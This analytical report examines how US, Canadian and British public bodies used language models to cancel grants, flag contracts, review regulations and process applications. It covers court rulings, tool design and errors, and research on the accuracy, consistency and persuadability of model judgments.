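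The first violation was of the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. As in the library cases, the first question was whether the speech was the government's own, because the government can change its own message. McMahon applied a three-part test from *Shurtleff v. City of Boston*, a 2022 Supreme Court decision, which looks at the history of the programme, who the public is likely to think is speaking, and how much control the government has over the content. Congress founded the NEH to encourage freedom of thought and inquiry. Funded works carry a disclaimer that their views are not necessarily the agency's, and the grantees own the copyright. She concluded that the grants support private speech, and McDonald had testified to the same effect. This seems clearly right, and the case for private speech is much easier to make here than for a library's collection, because few people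 would take a professor's book on Algerian literature for a statement by the United States.

A government that funds private speech may not favour or punish speakers for their opinions. Courts call doing so viewpoint discrimination and presume that it is unconstitutional. Following *Thakur v. Trump*, a 2025 appeals court decision, McMahon defined DEI as the viewpoint that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable. The government admitted that it had cancelled grants because of their perceived relation to DEI, and on her reasoning this was enough to establish viewpoint discrimination.

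Some of the cancelled grants funded work unrelated to DEI, such as a history of plastics, which expresses no opinion about excluded groups. McMahon relied on *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016) to conclude that cancelling these grants was still viewpoint discrimination. In that case, a city demoted a police officer because his superiors wrongly believed he was supporting a candidate for mayor, and the Supreme Court held that he could sue. The government's reason for acting is what matters, even if it rests on a factual mistake. A grantee whose project ChatGPT misclassified therefore has the same claim as one whose project it classified correctly.

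It is harder to say whether "relates to DEI" describes an opinion or only a subject. Fox's question would also cover a book arguing that diversity programmes do harm. A digital archive of Black newspapers has a subject, but it doesn't obviously take a position. The distinction matters because governments are often allowed to choose which subjects to fund, and McMahon moves between "subject" and "viewpoint" rather quickly. Her best evidence that opinion was the target comes from outside the prompt. DOGE announced that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes", and according to a 31 March email, only grants that seemed not to conflict with the administration's priorities would be spared.

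She also held that DOGE had discriminated by political association, by treating grants as suspect because they came from the Biden administration. McDonald had testified that the aim was to "start afresh" with "a clean slate". This part of the ruling protects the grantees whose projects nobody had marked as DEI. Its reasoning seems somewhat insecure to me, since winning a grant through peer review is weak evidence of any tie to the president at the time.

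McMahon's point about mistaken perceptions applies here too, however.

### Does the government have to pay for every project?

The government's best argument was that declining to fund speech is different from suppressing it. A scholar who loses a grant can still write the book. Any agency that funds the humanities has to favor some content over other content, and voters had just elected a president who promised different priorities. Three Supreme Court decisions support this position.

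In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the Court held that Congress could refuse to subsidise a nonprofit group's lobbying through tax-deductible donations without violating anyone's freedom of speech. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), it upheld rules that kept federal family-planning money out of programmes that included abortion, because the government had only chosen to fund one activity and not another. *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) is closest to the NEH's situation. Congress had told the NEH's sister agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants, and the Court declined to strike down the instruction.

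McMahon accepted the principle but held that it didn't cover what DOGE had done. In *Regan* and *Rust*, Congress itself had set the limit on funding. It had set no such limit for the NEH. Instead, the statute authorises support for work that reflects the "diversity and richness" of American culture, including the culture of minority and tribal communities, and directs the chairperson to give "particular regard" to scholars and institutions "that have traditionally been underrepresented". DOGE had treated some of the things Congress told the agency to look for as grounds for cancellation. McMahon added that both *Regan* and *Finley* warn against using subsidies to suppress particular ideas.

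She also compared the cancellations to a 2013 case about groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad. The Court let the government forbid the use of its money to promote prostitution, but did not let it require the groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The comparison is imperfect because that requirement controlled what the groups said outside the funded programme, whereas DOGE withdrew money only from the funded projects. The argument from the NEH's statute is stronger, but if Congress rewrote the law to exclude certain subjects, the government's reliance on *Rust* would be much more plausible.

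McMahon left a new administration free to set different priorities for future grants, within the statute and the Constitution. She objected to officials taking back existing grants because of the views they saw in them.

### Unequal treatment

The second constitutional violation concerned equal protection, which the courts read into the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. How closely a judge examines a distinction between people depends on its basis. Most distinctions need only a rational connection to a legitimate aim. One based on race, ethnicity, national origin or religion must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny that governments rarely pass. Courts apply an intermediate test to distinctions based on sex, and New York's federal courts also apply a stricter test than rational connection to those based on sexual orientation.

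The government argued for the most lenient legal test, saying it had not classified grants by protected characteristics. Strong evidence contradicted this. Fox's keywords named particular groups. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black people after the Civil War, because the event had affected Black civil rights. When a lawyer asked Fox why that made the film DEI, he answered, "It's focused on a singular race." The list of grants to keep included work on Victorian poets and a German theologian, but nothing about Indigenous Americans.

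McMahon therefore applied the stricter tests, which the government made no serious attempt to meet. She found that the cancellations failed the easiest test as well. The government had cited merit, an end to preferential treatment, and less waste. But DOGE hadn't compared the merit of any projects, nobody had identified a better applicant who lost out, and a study of the civil rights movement does not become wasteful because it is about Black people.

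The government could exploit a gap in this reasoning. Equal protection is a right of persons, and Fox was sorting projects. His test would have cancelled a white historian's grant to study the Colfax Massacre and might have spared a Black scholar's grant to study German philosophy. McMahon treats the case as express classification by race and gives this difference little attention. A defender of the ruling could reply that a government ranks the groups themselves when it counts one group's history as a defect and another's as normal. That seems a good reply, but it needs more argument than the opinion provides.

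### The criterion and the tool

Neither constitutional holding depends on the use of ChatGPT. If Fox had hired historians who read every application and correctly picked out the projects about race, sex and religion, DOGE would still have cancelled grants for their perceived viewpoint and by reference to protected traits. Grantees won even when ChatGPT had not flagged their projects. They included Nicole Jenkins, whose book was flagged by NEH staff, and others whom neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. When the government argued that the court would have to check whether each grant really was DEI, McMahon answered that the accuracy of the label did not matter, because the label alone had marked the grant for termination.

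ChatGPT did change the scale of the damage. Without it, Fox would have needed another way to find DEI in over a thousand grants that staff had cleared, and it is hard to imagine a human reader listing the grant on Roman laws. Using ChatGPT also left unusually good evidence, because Fox's spreadsheet had a column for the reason beside each grant, which officials who discriminate seldom write down.

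Fox took no steps to stop ChatGPT from relying on race or sex, and McMahon rejected the government's attempt to blame the chatbot for the result. The tool could create a constitutional problem of its own. An official might ask a neutral question, such as whether a project is wasteful, and use a model that tends to answer "Yes" for projects about minorities. If the official copied those answers into a decision, that might violate equal protection even though the official never chose a discriminatory criterion.

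The two holdings give grantees much less protection against ordinary mistakes. If Congress had lawfully barred the NEH from funding research on urban planning, and a chatbot had wrongly put the Roman laws in that category, the editors could not claim viewpoint discrimination or unequal treatment by race. They would have to argue under the Administrative Procedure Act that the agency had decided carelessly. McMahon did not decide the claims under that statute.

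### The order and the appeal

McMahon declared the cancellations void and permanently barred the government from enforcing them. The government must withdraw the notices and tell the grantees about the ruling, and it may not use the cancellations as grounds for spending the money elsewhere. She certified a class action, so the order covers grantees who never sued. The order does not require the government to pay anyone immediately. Grantees who claim the government owes them money under their grant agreements may need to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the United States.

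The case is now before the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York. The court is considering whether cancelling grants for studying race, gender and other protected traits violated equal protection, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, an undated page about the litigation from the Constitutional Accountability Center. The plaintiffs have separately appealed McMahon's earlier dismissal of their claims over the closing of NEH offices and programmes. When ACLS announced the May ruling, it said oral argument in that appeal was set for 29 May 2026.

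## Sorting contracts, regulations and personal applications

The executive order of 26 February 2025 that gave agencies 30 days to review their grants also covered contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and about 1,200 clinics for US veterans, had some 76,000 contracts to review. DOGE sent the department a software engineer, Sahil Lavingia, who had no experience of health care or government. He started on 17 March, and on his second day he finished the first version of a program to sort the contracts, using AI to help write the code. The program used an OpenAI model to judge whether each contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the department could cancel.

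ProPublica (2025), a non-profit news organisation, obtained the code and the contracts the code had flagged, and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement. Lavingia had also put a version of the code online with Elon Musk's permission, so the full prompt is public, which is rare.

### How the contract tool worked

The program ran the model twice on the start of each contract. The first time, the model had to extract the contract's number, vendor, purpose and total value, writing "Not found" for anything missing. The second time, it also received a list of criteria and had to decide whether the contract was munchable.

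Both times, the program cut the contract off after 10,000 characters. ProPublica estimates that at about 2,500 words, but at six characters per word, including the space, it would be closer to 1,700. The model received only the first few pages, which contain little more than summary information. The experts noted that OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the department already had a contract for, but he could still have submitted long contracts in pieces.

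The criteria were much more detailed than Fox's single question about DEI. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints them with ProPublica's commentary. The criteria ranked contracts by distance from the patient. The model was to spare "Level 0", which was direct care such as a bedside nurse, and "Level 1", which was "necessary consultants that can't be insourced". Anything at "Level 2+", meaning "multiple layers removed from veterans care", was munchable, as was any service the department's own employees could easily take over. The criteria also included long lists of audits to spare, "soft services" to cut and tasks that staff could supposedly do themselves, from call centres to PowerPoint slides.

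The prompt was long, but its criteria were unclear. It did not explain how to count layers or which consultants were necessary, and it left out how the department works and which contracts federal law requires. Some instructions also conflicted. The model was supposed to spare the "maintenance of critical medical equipment" but cut "healthcare technology management", which is what hospitals usually call the upkeep of medical equipment.

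One part of the prompt listed three clarifications "based on past analysis errors". Each told the model to flag a kind of contract that it had been letting through. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably looked at earlier results and complained, "It's not being aggressive enough." ProPublica found no correction telling the model to flag fewer contracts. Each correction that only adds flags makes a tool flag more contracts, whether or not the extra flags are right.

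### What it got wrong

The clearest mistakes were in the contract values, because each contract has a correct value. The model's output listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases the program had given the model an outdated version of the contract, and in others the model extracted an irrelevant number. The task didn't require a language model, since public databases such as USASpending already list the correct values. Waldo Jaquith, a former Obama appointee who has overseen IT contracting at the Treasury, said that DOGE was looking for information "where it's easy to get, rather than where it's correct". Sorting the column would also have exposed the problem by grouping the repeated figures together. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected these errors.

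The model misjudged a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, for a different reason. It found none of the details it was asked to extract and wrote "Not found" in every field. It still called the contract munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The second pass had no option for too little information, so the model guessed that the contract could be cancelled. Under the prompt's own rules, a contract for maintaining critical medical equipment should have been safe from cancellation.

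The model also flagged many audit and compliance contracts as "soft services", although the prompt listed such audits as exceptions. But the criterion was at fault when the model flagged the contracts that supplied VA offices with internet access. Its stated reason was that a data connection was several layers removed from patient care, which is true, but a hospital can't run without one. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, made a similar objection to the list of tasks for employees to take over, since many of them are cheaper to contract out. The model flagged more than 500 contracts as work that employees could take over, at a time when the department had a hiring freeze and was planning to cut about 80,000 jobs.

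The prompt also told the model to flag contracts related to DEI, again without defining the term, but the model flagged very few for that reason. The first pages of a supply contract seldom mention such topics, while humanities project descriptions often do, so the harm an undefined term causes depends partly on the material.

ProPublica reported examples and criticised the method, but did not report checking a random sample of the flagged contracts, so the list's precision is unknown. A current model given the full text of each contract would probably avoid the false values and the guess about the ceiling lifts. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a necessary consultant.

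### What the department did with the list

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia says he put those at the top of a list, with the others below, and gave the list to VA employees. He also says that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. In a statement that ProPublica reported in June 2025, the department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, described "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by contracting officials, senior leaders and the employees responsible for each contract.

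Some staff described a more hurried process. One recalled having a few hours to justify keeping a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to one sentence of 255 characters. Both accounts predate Lavingia's analysis, so they describe DOGE's earlier reviews and not necessarily what happened to his list. Many people inside the department also told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

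The numbers partly support the department. Democrats on the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs counted 655 cancelled contracts by early June. Even if all of them were on the list, about two-thirds of the flagged contracts had not been cancelled by then, so a flag did not determine the outcome as a "Yes" from ChatGPT nearly always did at the NEH. ProPublica could match only about two dozen cancellations to the list, including one contract for maintaining a gene sequencer used in cancer research and one for analysing blood samples. The true number could be higher, because the department had not released a complete and accurate list of its cancellations.

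A match doesn't prove that the flag caused the cancellation, either. In a letter asking the department's inspector general to investigate (Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, 2025), lawmakers dated the start of the cancellations to soon after 20 January, two months before the tool existed.

### Asking which rules the law requires

DOGE also built a tool to judge regulations, the binding rules that agencies write under powers from Congress. The Washington Post obtained a presentation about the tool dated 1 July 2025. *DOGE Builds AI Tool In Attempt To Eliminate 50% of US Government* (JL, 2025) reposts the newspaper's report. The plan was to examine about 200,000 federal regulations and remove half of them by January 2026. The presentation divided the regulations into 50 per cent that no statute required, 38 per cent that a statute required, and 12 per cent that were not required but that agencies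 needed.

The main trial site was the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), where the tool was called SweetREX, after the DOGE associate Christopher Sweet. Democracy Forward, a legal organisation that opposes many of the administration's policies, obtained the instructions and slides under the Freedom of Information Act. These documents describe the method in some detail, and HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) lists nine criteria for removing a rule.

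Several criteria are legal questions, such as whether a rule lacks a clear basis in "the best reading" of the statute. That phrase comes from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that required courts to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies. Three other criteria are whether a rule's costs exceed its benefits, whether it impedes innovation and whether it burdens small businesses. Another is whether the rule merely repeats the statute.

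The tool had better material to work from than ChatGPT had at Mason City or the NEH. For each section of the regulations, the program fetched the text of the statutes that the section cites as its authority and gave it to the model. That text is useful for judging whether a rule matches its statute, but it is little help in judging whether the rule costs too much. The slide on the model's inputs lists no economic data.

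The spreadsheet that staff received also framed the legal question misleadingly. One column recorded whether each section was "statutorily required", and a "NO" was a recommendation to delete it. But Congress often allows an agency to make rules without requiring any particular one, so a rule can be lawful and useful without being required. DOGE acknowledged this in its own 12 per cent category.

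The only direct evidence of mistakes comes from a HUD employee who took part in the review and spoke anonymously to the Washington Post. The employee said that in a couple of places the tool had reported that a rule went beyond its statute when "the AI read the language wrong". This is one person's account and gives no error rate, but it does show that a model can misread a text even when given the right one. A former Labor Department official went further in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, saying it was "just infeasible" for a language model to make reasoned judgments under *Loper Bright*. The official offered no test of that opinion.

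### Deletion as the default

HUD's staff were supposed to review every recommendation and, according to the slides, would have full control. But the instructions described the proposed eliminations as "the default case" and made deleting a section much easier than keeping it. A reviewer who agreed that a section could go chose "AGREE" and had almost nothing more to do. A reviewer who wanted to keep it had to write three or four sentences on why it was essential, then go through it again for parts to delete. A reviewer who wanted to delete a section that the tool had recommended keeping had to write only one sentence.

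The tool's finding was meant to be about the law, even if the administration was entitled, as a matter of policy, to set the burden of proof to favor fewer rules. Whether a statute requires a rule doesn't depend on how long the reviewer's explanation is. Staff who are short of time will let some wrong findings through, and these instructions ensured that most of those would favor deletion.

In its presentation, DOGE claimed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks. Those decisions did not repeal the rules, although The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* took the claim to mean that they had. Repealing a regulation normally requires a published proposal and a public comment period, and a HUD spokesperson told the Post that the department had made no final decisions. According to FedScoop, the records do not show whether HUD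 ever rescinded a rule on the tool's recommendation. In the same presentation, DOGE credited the tool with writing all the deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the Post could not confirm.

The full prompt, over 8,000 words by DOGE's count, is not public. Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation reported in July 2026 that HUD had withheld over 100 documents on the project, arguing that prompts are part of an agency's confidential deliberations. This secrecy makes the tool much harder to criticise than the VA's flawed one.

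Like HUD, the VA has used AI to review its own rules. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* reports that the VA used it to select guidance documents for repeal, and that the General Services Administration published a guide in February 2025 urging other agencies to do similar work.

### Applications from individuals

Kémy Adé has a doctorate in the immunology of ageing from the Sorbonne and was a postdoctoral researcher at McMaster University when she applied for permanent residence in Canada. The immigration department refused her application because, it said, her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. Its refusal letter listed those duties as wiring control circuits, building robot panels, programming and troubleshooting. She had never done any of this or mentioned it in her application, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), which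 relies on the Toronto Star's report.

The letter also carried a notice that the department had used generative AI in processing the application and that an officer had verified the content. The Star, as quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, believed this was the first time the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI in a refusal. An officer who compared the letter with the application should have noticed the mismatch.

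The department therefore clearly used a language model, and the model probably, but not certainly, caused the error. Models do invent plausible details, but the list of duties also reads like a real electrician's or technician's job, so somebody may have mixed up two applicants' files, with or without a model's help. Headlines that call the duties "AI-invented" overstate the evidence.

The *Question Period Note*, a briefing from the same department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), states that IRCC's models approve straightforward cases and never automatically refuse anyone. Adé's refusal is compatible with that policy, because a model that only summarises a file or drafts a letter can still introduce the false fact that leads an officer to refuse.

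The British Home Office has tested summaries of this kind on asylum claims. One tool condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview, and another finds and summarises official information about conditions in the claimant's country. A caseworker still decides each claim. In its own evaluation, published in 2025, the Home Office found that the first tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case and the second 37 minutes per search. It also removed 9 per cent of the interview summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript.

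Those errors matter because caseworkers often judge a claimant's credibility from small differences between accounts, and a summary can create or hide such a difference. The references let caseworkers check the summary. But most of the 23 minutes saved presumably comes from reading less of the transcript, so a caseworker who checks everything will save little time.

Nevada planned to go further with unemployment benefits. In 2024 the state's employment department arranged for a Google model to read the transcript and evidence from an appeal hearing and draft a ruling, which a human referee would review. Officials hoped this would cut the time for some rulings from hours to about five minutes. A local legal aid organisation objected that saving that much time would require a very cursory review. The objection seems right if reviewing includes reading the evidence, but less so if the referee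 heard the case and remembers it well.

### A football match that never happened

In the autumn of 2025, a safety group in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa after West Midlands Police advised against letting them attend. The police's report included as evidence a previous match between Maccabi and West Ham, a London club, that had never taken place.

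Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, at first told Members of Parliament that the force had found the match through an ordinary web search. In January 2026 he apologised and acknowledged that it had come from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot built on a general-purpose language model. He retired soon afterwards. An official inspection also criticised parts of the police's evidence that had nothing to do with AI, so the group might well have reached the same decision without the false match.

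An officer used a chatbot for research, and its answer went into the report as an ordinary fact. The safety group and the chief constable did not know that a chatbot was involved, so the group had no reason to look for a chatbot's mistakes. Nobody asked the chatbot whether to exclude the supporters, so rules that apply only when a public body uses AI to decide would not cover this kind of error. An ordinary check that the event in the evidence took place would have found the error quickly.

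### Comparing the cases

| Item judged | Criterion | What the model had | Who checked | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VA contracts | Distance from patient care; ease of doing the work in-house | The first 10,000 characters | Several levels of staff, by the VA's account | At least two dozen flagged contracts cancelled |
| HUD regulations | Nine tests of law and policy | Each section and the statutes it cites | Programme staff and lawyers, with deletion as the default | No repeal traced to the tool |
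| Canadian residence application | Match between duties and claimed experience | Not public | An officer, by the department's account | Refusal |
| British asylum interviews | None; the model summarised | The interview transcript | The caseworker deciding the claim | Possible effect on the caseworker's decision |
| Nevada benefit appeals (as planned) | Entitlement to unemployment benefit | Hearing transcript and evidence | A referee | Benefit granted or refused |
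| Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters | None; the model did research | Not public | Nobody caught the error in time | Supporters excluded, partly on false evidence |

Better source material prevents some errors, but the amount of text a model receives is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake will do. HUD's tool had the fullest material and still misread statutes, but a wrong finding would normally have to go through a public comment period before it changed anything. The false football match, a single line in a report, went directly into a decision.

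The cases also differ in who could have noticed a mistake. A contracting officer knows what a ceiling lift is for, and Adé knew that she had never wired a control panel. Someone who sees only a summary or a spreadsheet row is much less likely to notice an error. The VA and HUD both had knowledgeable staff available, so the time those staff had and the effort it took to disagree mattered a great deal.

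### The savings officials claim

In its slides for HUD, DOGE promised a 93 per cent saving in staff time. According to the Post, DOGE estimated that removing 100,000 regulations by existing methods would take 3.6 million hours, or 36 hours each. FedScoop reports a fall from 36 hours to 2.4, or 93 per cent, but describes these as the hours needed to review more than 100,000 public comments. The match with the Post's 36 hours per regulation suggests that they cover the whole process of repealing one section.

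For the comments alone, HUD's slide appears to put lawyers' time at an average of 10 hours per section without AI and 12 minutes with it. The former Labor Department official objected that even hurried reviews often took weeks. If so, DOGE's estimate of the time needed without AI was too low, and AI could save more time than DOGE claimed. But such a large error also suggests that nobody had measured the work. The Post could not establish where the estimates came from or how DOGE had calculated a further benefit of $3.3 trillion a year.

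The Home Office's figures of 23 and 37 minutes are more believable because they come from a trial with caseworkers. But they measure only speed, and a faster decision saves nothing if the claimant wins on appeal because the summary was wrong.

At the VA, Kasperowicz said that ending contracts would free "billions of dollars" for veterans' care. DOGE's contract figures in general warrant caution. In August 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, published a review of the savings listed on DOGE's website. Defense News (2026) reported that DOGE claimed more than $61 billion from 13,476 terminated contracts. Federal procurement data showed no termination for 2,503 of them, which accounted for $27.4 billion.

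The auditors did not attribute these errors to a language model. DOGE said it calculated savings by subtracting the money already committed from a contract's total value, so a wrong total would produce a wrong saving. But the auditors found that DOGE had not followed this method for most of its figures. One entry claimed $1.76 billion in savings from a contract for computer services at military hospitals, although DOGE had agreed with officials there to leave the contract alone. The claim was still on DOGE's website in July 2026.

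## How accurate the answers are, and what accuracy means here

Faster decisions help only if they are right often enough. Of the public bodies described so far, only the Home Office published anything like an error rate. For some of the questions officials ask a model, it isn't clear what would count as a wrong answer.

### What an answer has to match

A model's "yes" or "no" answer is accurate if it matches whether the item meets the criterion. Accuracy therefore depends on the criterion as well as the model.

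Some questions about content can be answered by checking the text. Iowa law lists six kinds of sex act, and two careful readers comparing a page with that list will seldom disagree about whether the page describes one. If a model gives a different answer, anyone can show the mistake by quoting the page.

Deciding whether a novel suits thirteen-year-olds takes trained judgment. Experienced librarians will disagree about some books, and no single passage can prove one of them wrong. The best available standard is what qualified people conclude after reading the book, so their disagreement limits what an accuracy figure can mean. If two librarians agree on 80 per cent of books, a model that agrees with each of them on 80 per cent has done about as well as a third librarian would. A model that agreed with one of them on 99 per cent would mostly have learned that librarian's tastes.

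Fox's question about the humanities grants, whether a project related "at all to DEI", is different again, because nobody had decided what would count.

### Can an answer to an undefined question be accurate?

Fox's question didn't define DEI, but some of the answers can still be judged right or wrong, because even vague words have clear cases. A training course for diversity officers relates to DEI on any sensible reading and an edition of Roman statutes does not, so ChatGPT was wrong to answer "Yes" for the Roman laws. Most material in the humanities falls between these clear cases. McMahon records, for example, that ChatGPT flagged a history of American women in Paris. That answer may fit some definitions of DEI, but it can't be judged accurate until someone chooses one.

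The labels a model gives can depend heavily on which definition it is given. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, collected 25 published definitions of six contested concepts, including terrorism, protest and hate speech. Three models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5) labelled the same texts under each definition, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Switching definitions changed between 2.9 and 61.0 per cent of the labels, depending on the concept and the model. Some of that might come from wording alone, so the researchers also paraphrased seven definitions without changing their content. The paraphrases changed 1.4 to 22.2 per cent of the labels. For every concept and every model, switching definitions changed more labels than paraphrasing did, by a factor of 1.8 to 7.0.

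Small differences between definitions were enough to change many labels. Two definitions of assassination, one of which counted only successful attacks, led to different labels on 19.5 to 29.2 per cent of the texts. All these definitions were reasonable and had been written down. If an official leaves the definition out, the labels will still fit some definition, but the official cannot know which.

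One of two ways to make the undefined question answerable is to give its words their ordinary meaning and treat the model as a guide to that meaning. Judge Kevin Newsom, of a US federal appeals court, did something like this in a case about whether insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. He asked chatbots what the word ordinarily means, reasoning that they had learned from an enormous range of everyday writing. Purushothama and colleagues tested that reasoning by comparing models' judgments of insurance disputes with those of 1,338 people in the United States. The match was moderate at best, and only for some models and some phrasings. A current model might well do better, but even a perfect prediction of a survey would only show an official how the public divides, and on a politically contested term like DEI it divides sharply.

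The other way is to say that the criterion was whatever Fox had in mind. To test this, Fox could mark a hundred descriptions without seeing ChatGPT's answers, and somebody could count the matches. A high score would show that ChatGPT was good at predicting Fox's opinions. The score wouldn't help to answer the legal question of whether the government may cancel grants based on those opinions.

### Works the model has not read

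In Mason City the model had only the books' titles, and at the NEH it had a few lines about each project. Few studies have directly measured the errors that come from having so little information, because researchers normally give the model the text they are asking about.

The fake-news part of the experiment by Mamaev and colleagues comes closest. The texts were single-sentence claims, but at least one of the definitions depended on facts about the news outlet, which the sentences did not contain. Under five of the six prompts, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same label to at least 98.8 per cent of the claims, so its answers could hardly have depended on what any particular claim was about. The figure of 61.0 per cent also comes from the fake-news part, and is therefore weak evidence of how definitions affect individual texts. A district that asks about titles alone runs a similar risk, but its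 answers will vary with each book's reputation and so look more discriminating.

A summary is better than a title, but whoever writes it has already decided what matters. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 US appeals decisions in which one judge had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 model to condense each case into five paragraphs, with the best arguments for both sides, and then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 who should win. Any two of these models gave the same answer 70 to 79 per cent of the time, but their answers matched the court's decision only 46 to 54 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

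We shouldn't expect a high score on cases that divided the judges. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the gap between the two sets of figures may exist because the summaries leaned towards one side, while the judges had the full record, or because the models had learned from similar material. In either case, an agency that gets the same answer from three models has less confirmation than it seems to have.

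### Leading questions and forced answers

Early in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz published a database of about 3,500 National Science Foundation research grants that he considered "woke". His aides had found them by searching project descriptions for 699 terms, including "women" and "segregation". ProPublica then prompted one of the models behind ChatGPT to read all the descriptions as if it were an investigative journalist looking for Marxist propaganda, "woke ideology" or DEI. The model tried to explain how each project might fit those themes, but found nothing for some.

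This is an illustration, not a measurement, and the blanks show that a leading prompt doesn't always produce a hit. But Fox's "at all" was leading in the same direction, and he testified that he used ChatGPT "to pull out anything related to DEI", so finding remote connections was a correct response to the instruction. Leading wording is therefore hard to detect from the answers, because each may be a defensible reply to the question the official typed.

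Purushothama and colleagues warn that people with an interest in the outcome could exploit a model's sensitivity to phrasing. An official can keep rewording a question until the model gives the desired answer, and the file will contain only the last attempt unless somebody saves them all.

Requiring a "Yes" or "No" creates a separate problem, which a recent study of grants illustrates. *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) examined 121,070 different descriptions of grants to American universities, taken from the tax returns of foundations and charities, to find out how much of the money was for research. Some descriptions are plain ("Cancer research"), but others consist only of the words "General support". Three people independently read a sample of 651 descriptions and could mark each as research, not research or unclear. They chose "unclear" for 16, 19 and 25 per cent.

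With only two options, the readers would have had to label all of those items "research" or "not research", and they would have labelled them differently. Of the items the first reader marked "unclear", the third marked an estimated 55 per cent "not research" and 29 per cent "research". A third option is easy to add to a prompt, and it lets the agency identify which items need human review or a better description.

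### The same question asked again

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mainly tested whether a model gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. They asked each model each of 500 questions 20 times, with the temperature at zero. Claude 3.5 named each party as the winner at least once on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. A legal expert who compared pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the same arguments differently. An official who asks a hard question once will therefore get a presentable opinion, with no sign that another run might produce an equally presentable one for the other side.

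These models are old, and the questions were hard by design. A newer paper, *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), tested models on the more routine work of sorting messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform, using a list of 72 codes. Each of four models did the task twice under identical conditions. The share of messages that got exactly the same codes both times ranged from 71.1 to 99.2 per cent, depending on the model.

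An overall score can hide this sort of variation. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave models multiple-choice reasoning questions and then changed only the labels on the options. GPT-4o answered 39 of 50 questions correctly both before and after the change, but five correct answers had become wrong and five wrong ones had become correct. It answered only 31 questions correctly in all three versions (original, relabelled and reordered). An agency that looked only at the totals would conclude that labels don't matter, but if each question had decided a person's case, five people would have lost because of the new labels.

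Not all models have this weakness. Satla and Nagaraj measured how many more answers changed after a reordering than after a repeat of the question. The difference was 16.6 percentage points in one group of ten model versions and 0.6 in another group of thirteen.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) found larger effects on legal disputes. They gave 20 models or model settings disputes that had divided appeal judges in the United States, England and Ireland, with an argument for each side. Swapping the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the steadiest, and the small GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the least steady. Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro before this part of the experiment, so the researchers had to use its successor and repeat the earlier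 runs. An agency might have to do the same when somebody challenges an old decision.

### Persuasion and pleasing the user

A good decision-maker listens to arguments without simply siding with the better advocate. To see how models handle this, Suttle and Lillis had four models of differing skill write the arguments, and assigned them to the two sides at random. If the quality of the advocacy made no difference, each advocate would win half the time. They measured the departure from that as

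p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for two advocates and n is the number of trials between them. A value of 0 means that they won equally often, and 0.5 means that one of them always won. On average the stronger advocate won between 58 and about 70 per cent of the time, depending on which model was judging. When the strongest faced the weakest, the range was from 63 to over 90 per cent.

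Stronger arguments ought to win more often, so a lower figure isn't necessarily better. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was among the hardest to sway, but it also changed its answer more often than any other model when the order changed, so it was probably close to guessing.

In most of the cases described so far, the official wrote the prompt and the author or grantee had no say. Suttle and Lillis also ran a one-sided test, which bears on McMahon's suspicion that ChatGPT supplied what Fox seemed to want. Each model first decided a dispute with no argument from either side. It then received an argument for the opposite result, either in a fresh prompt or as the user's reply to its decision.

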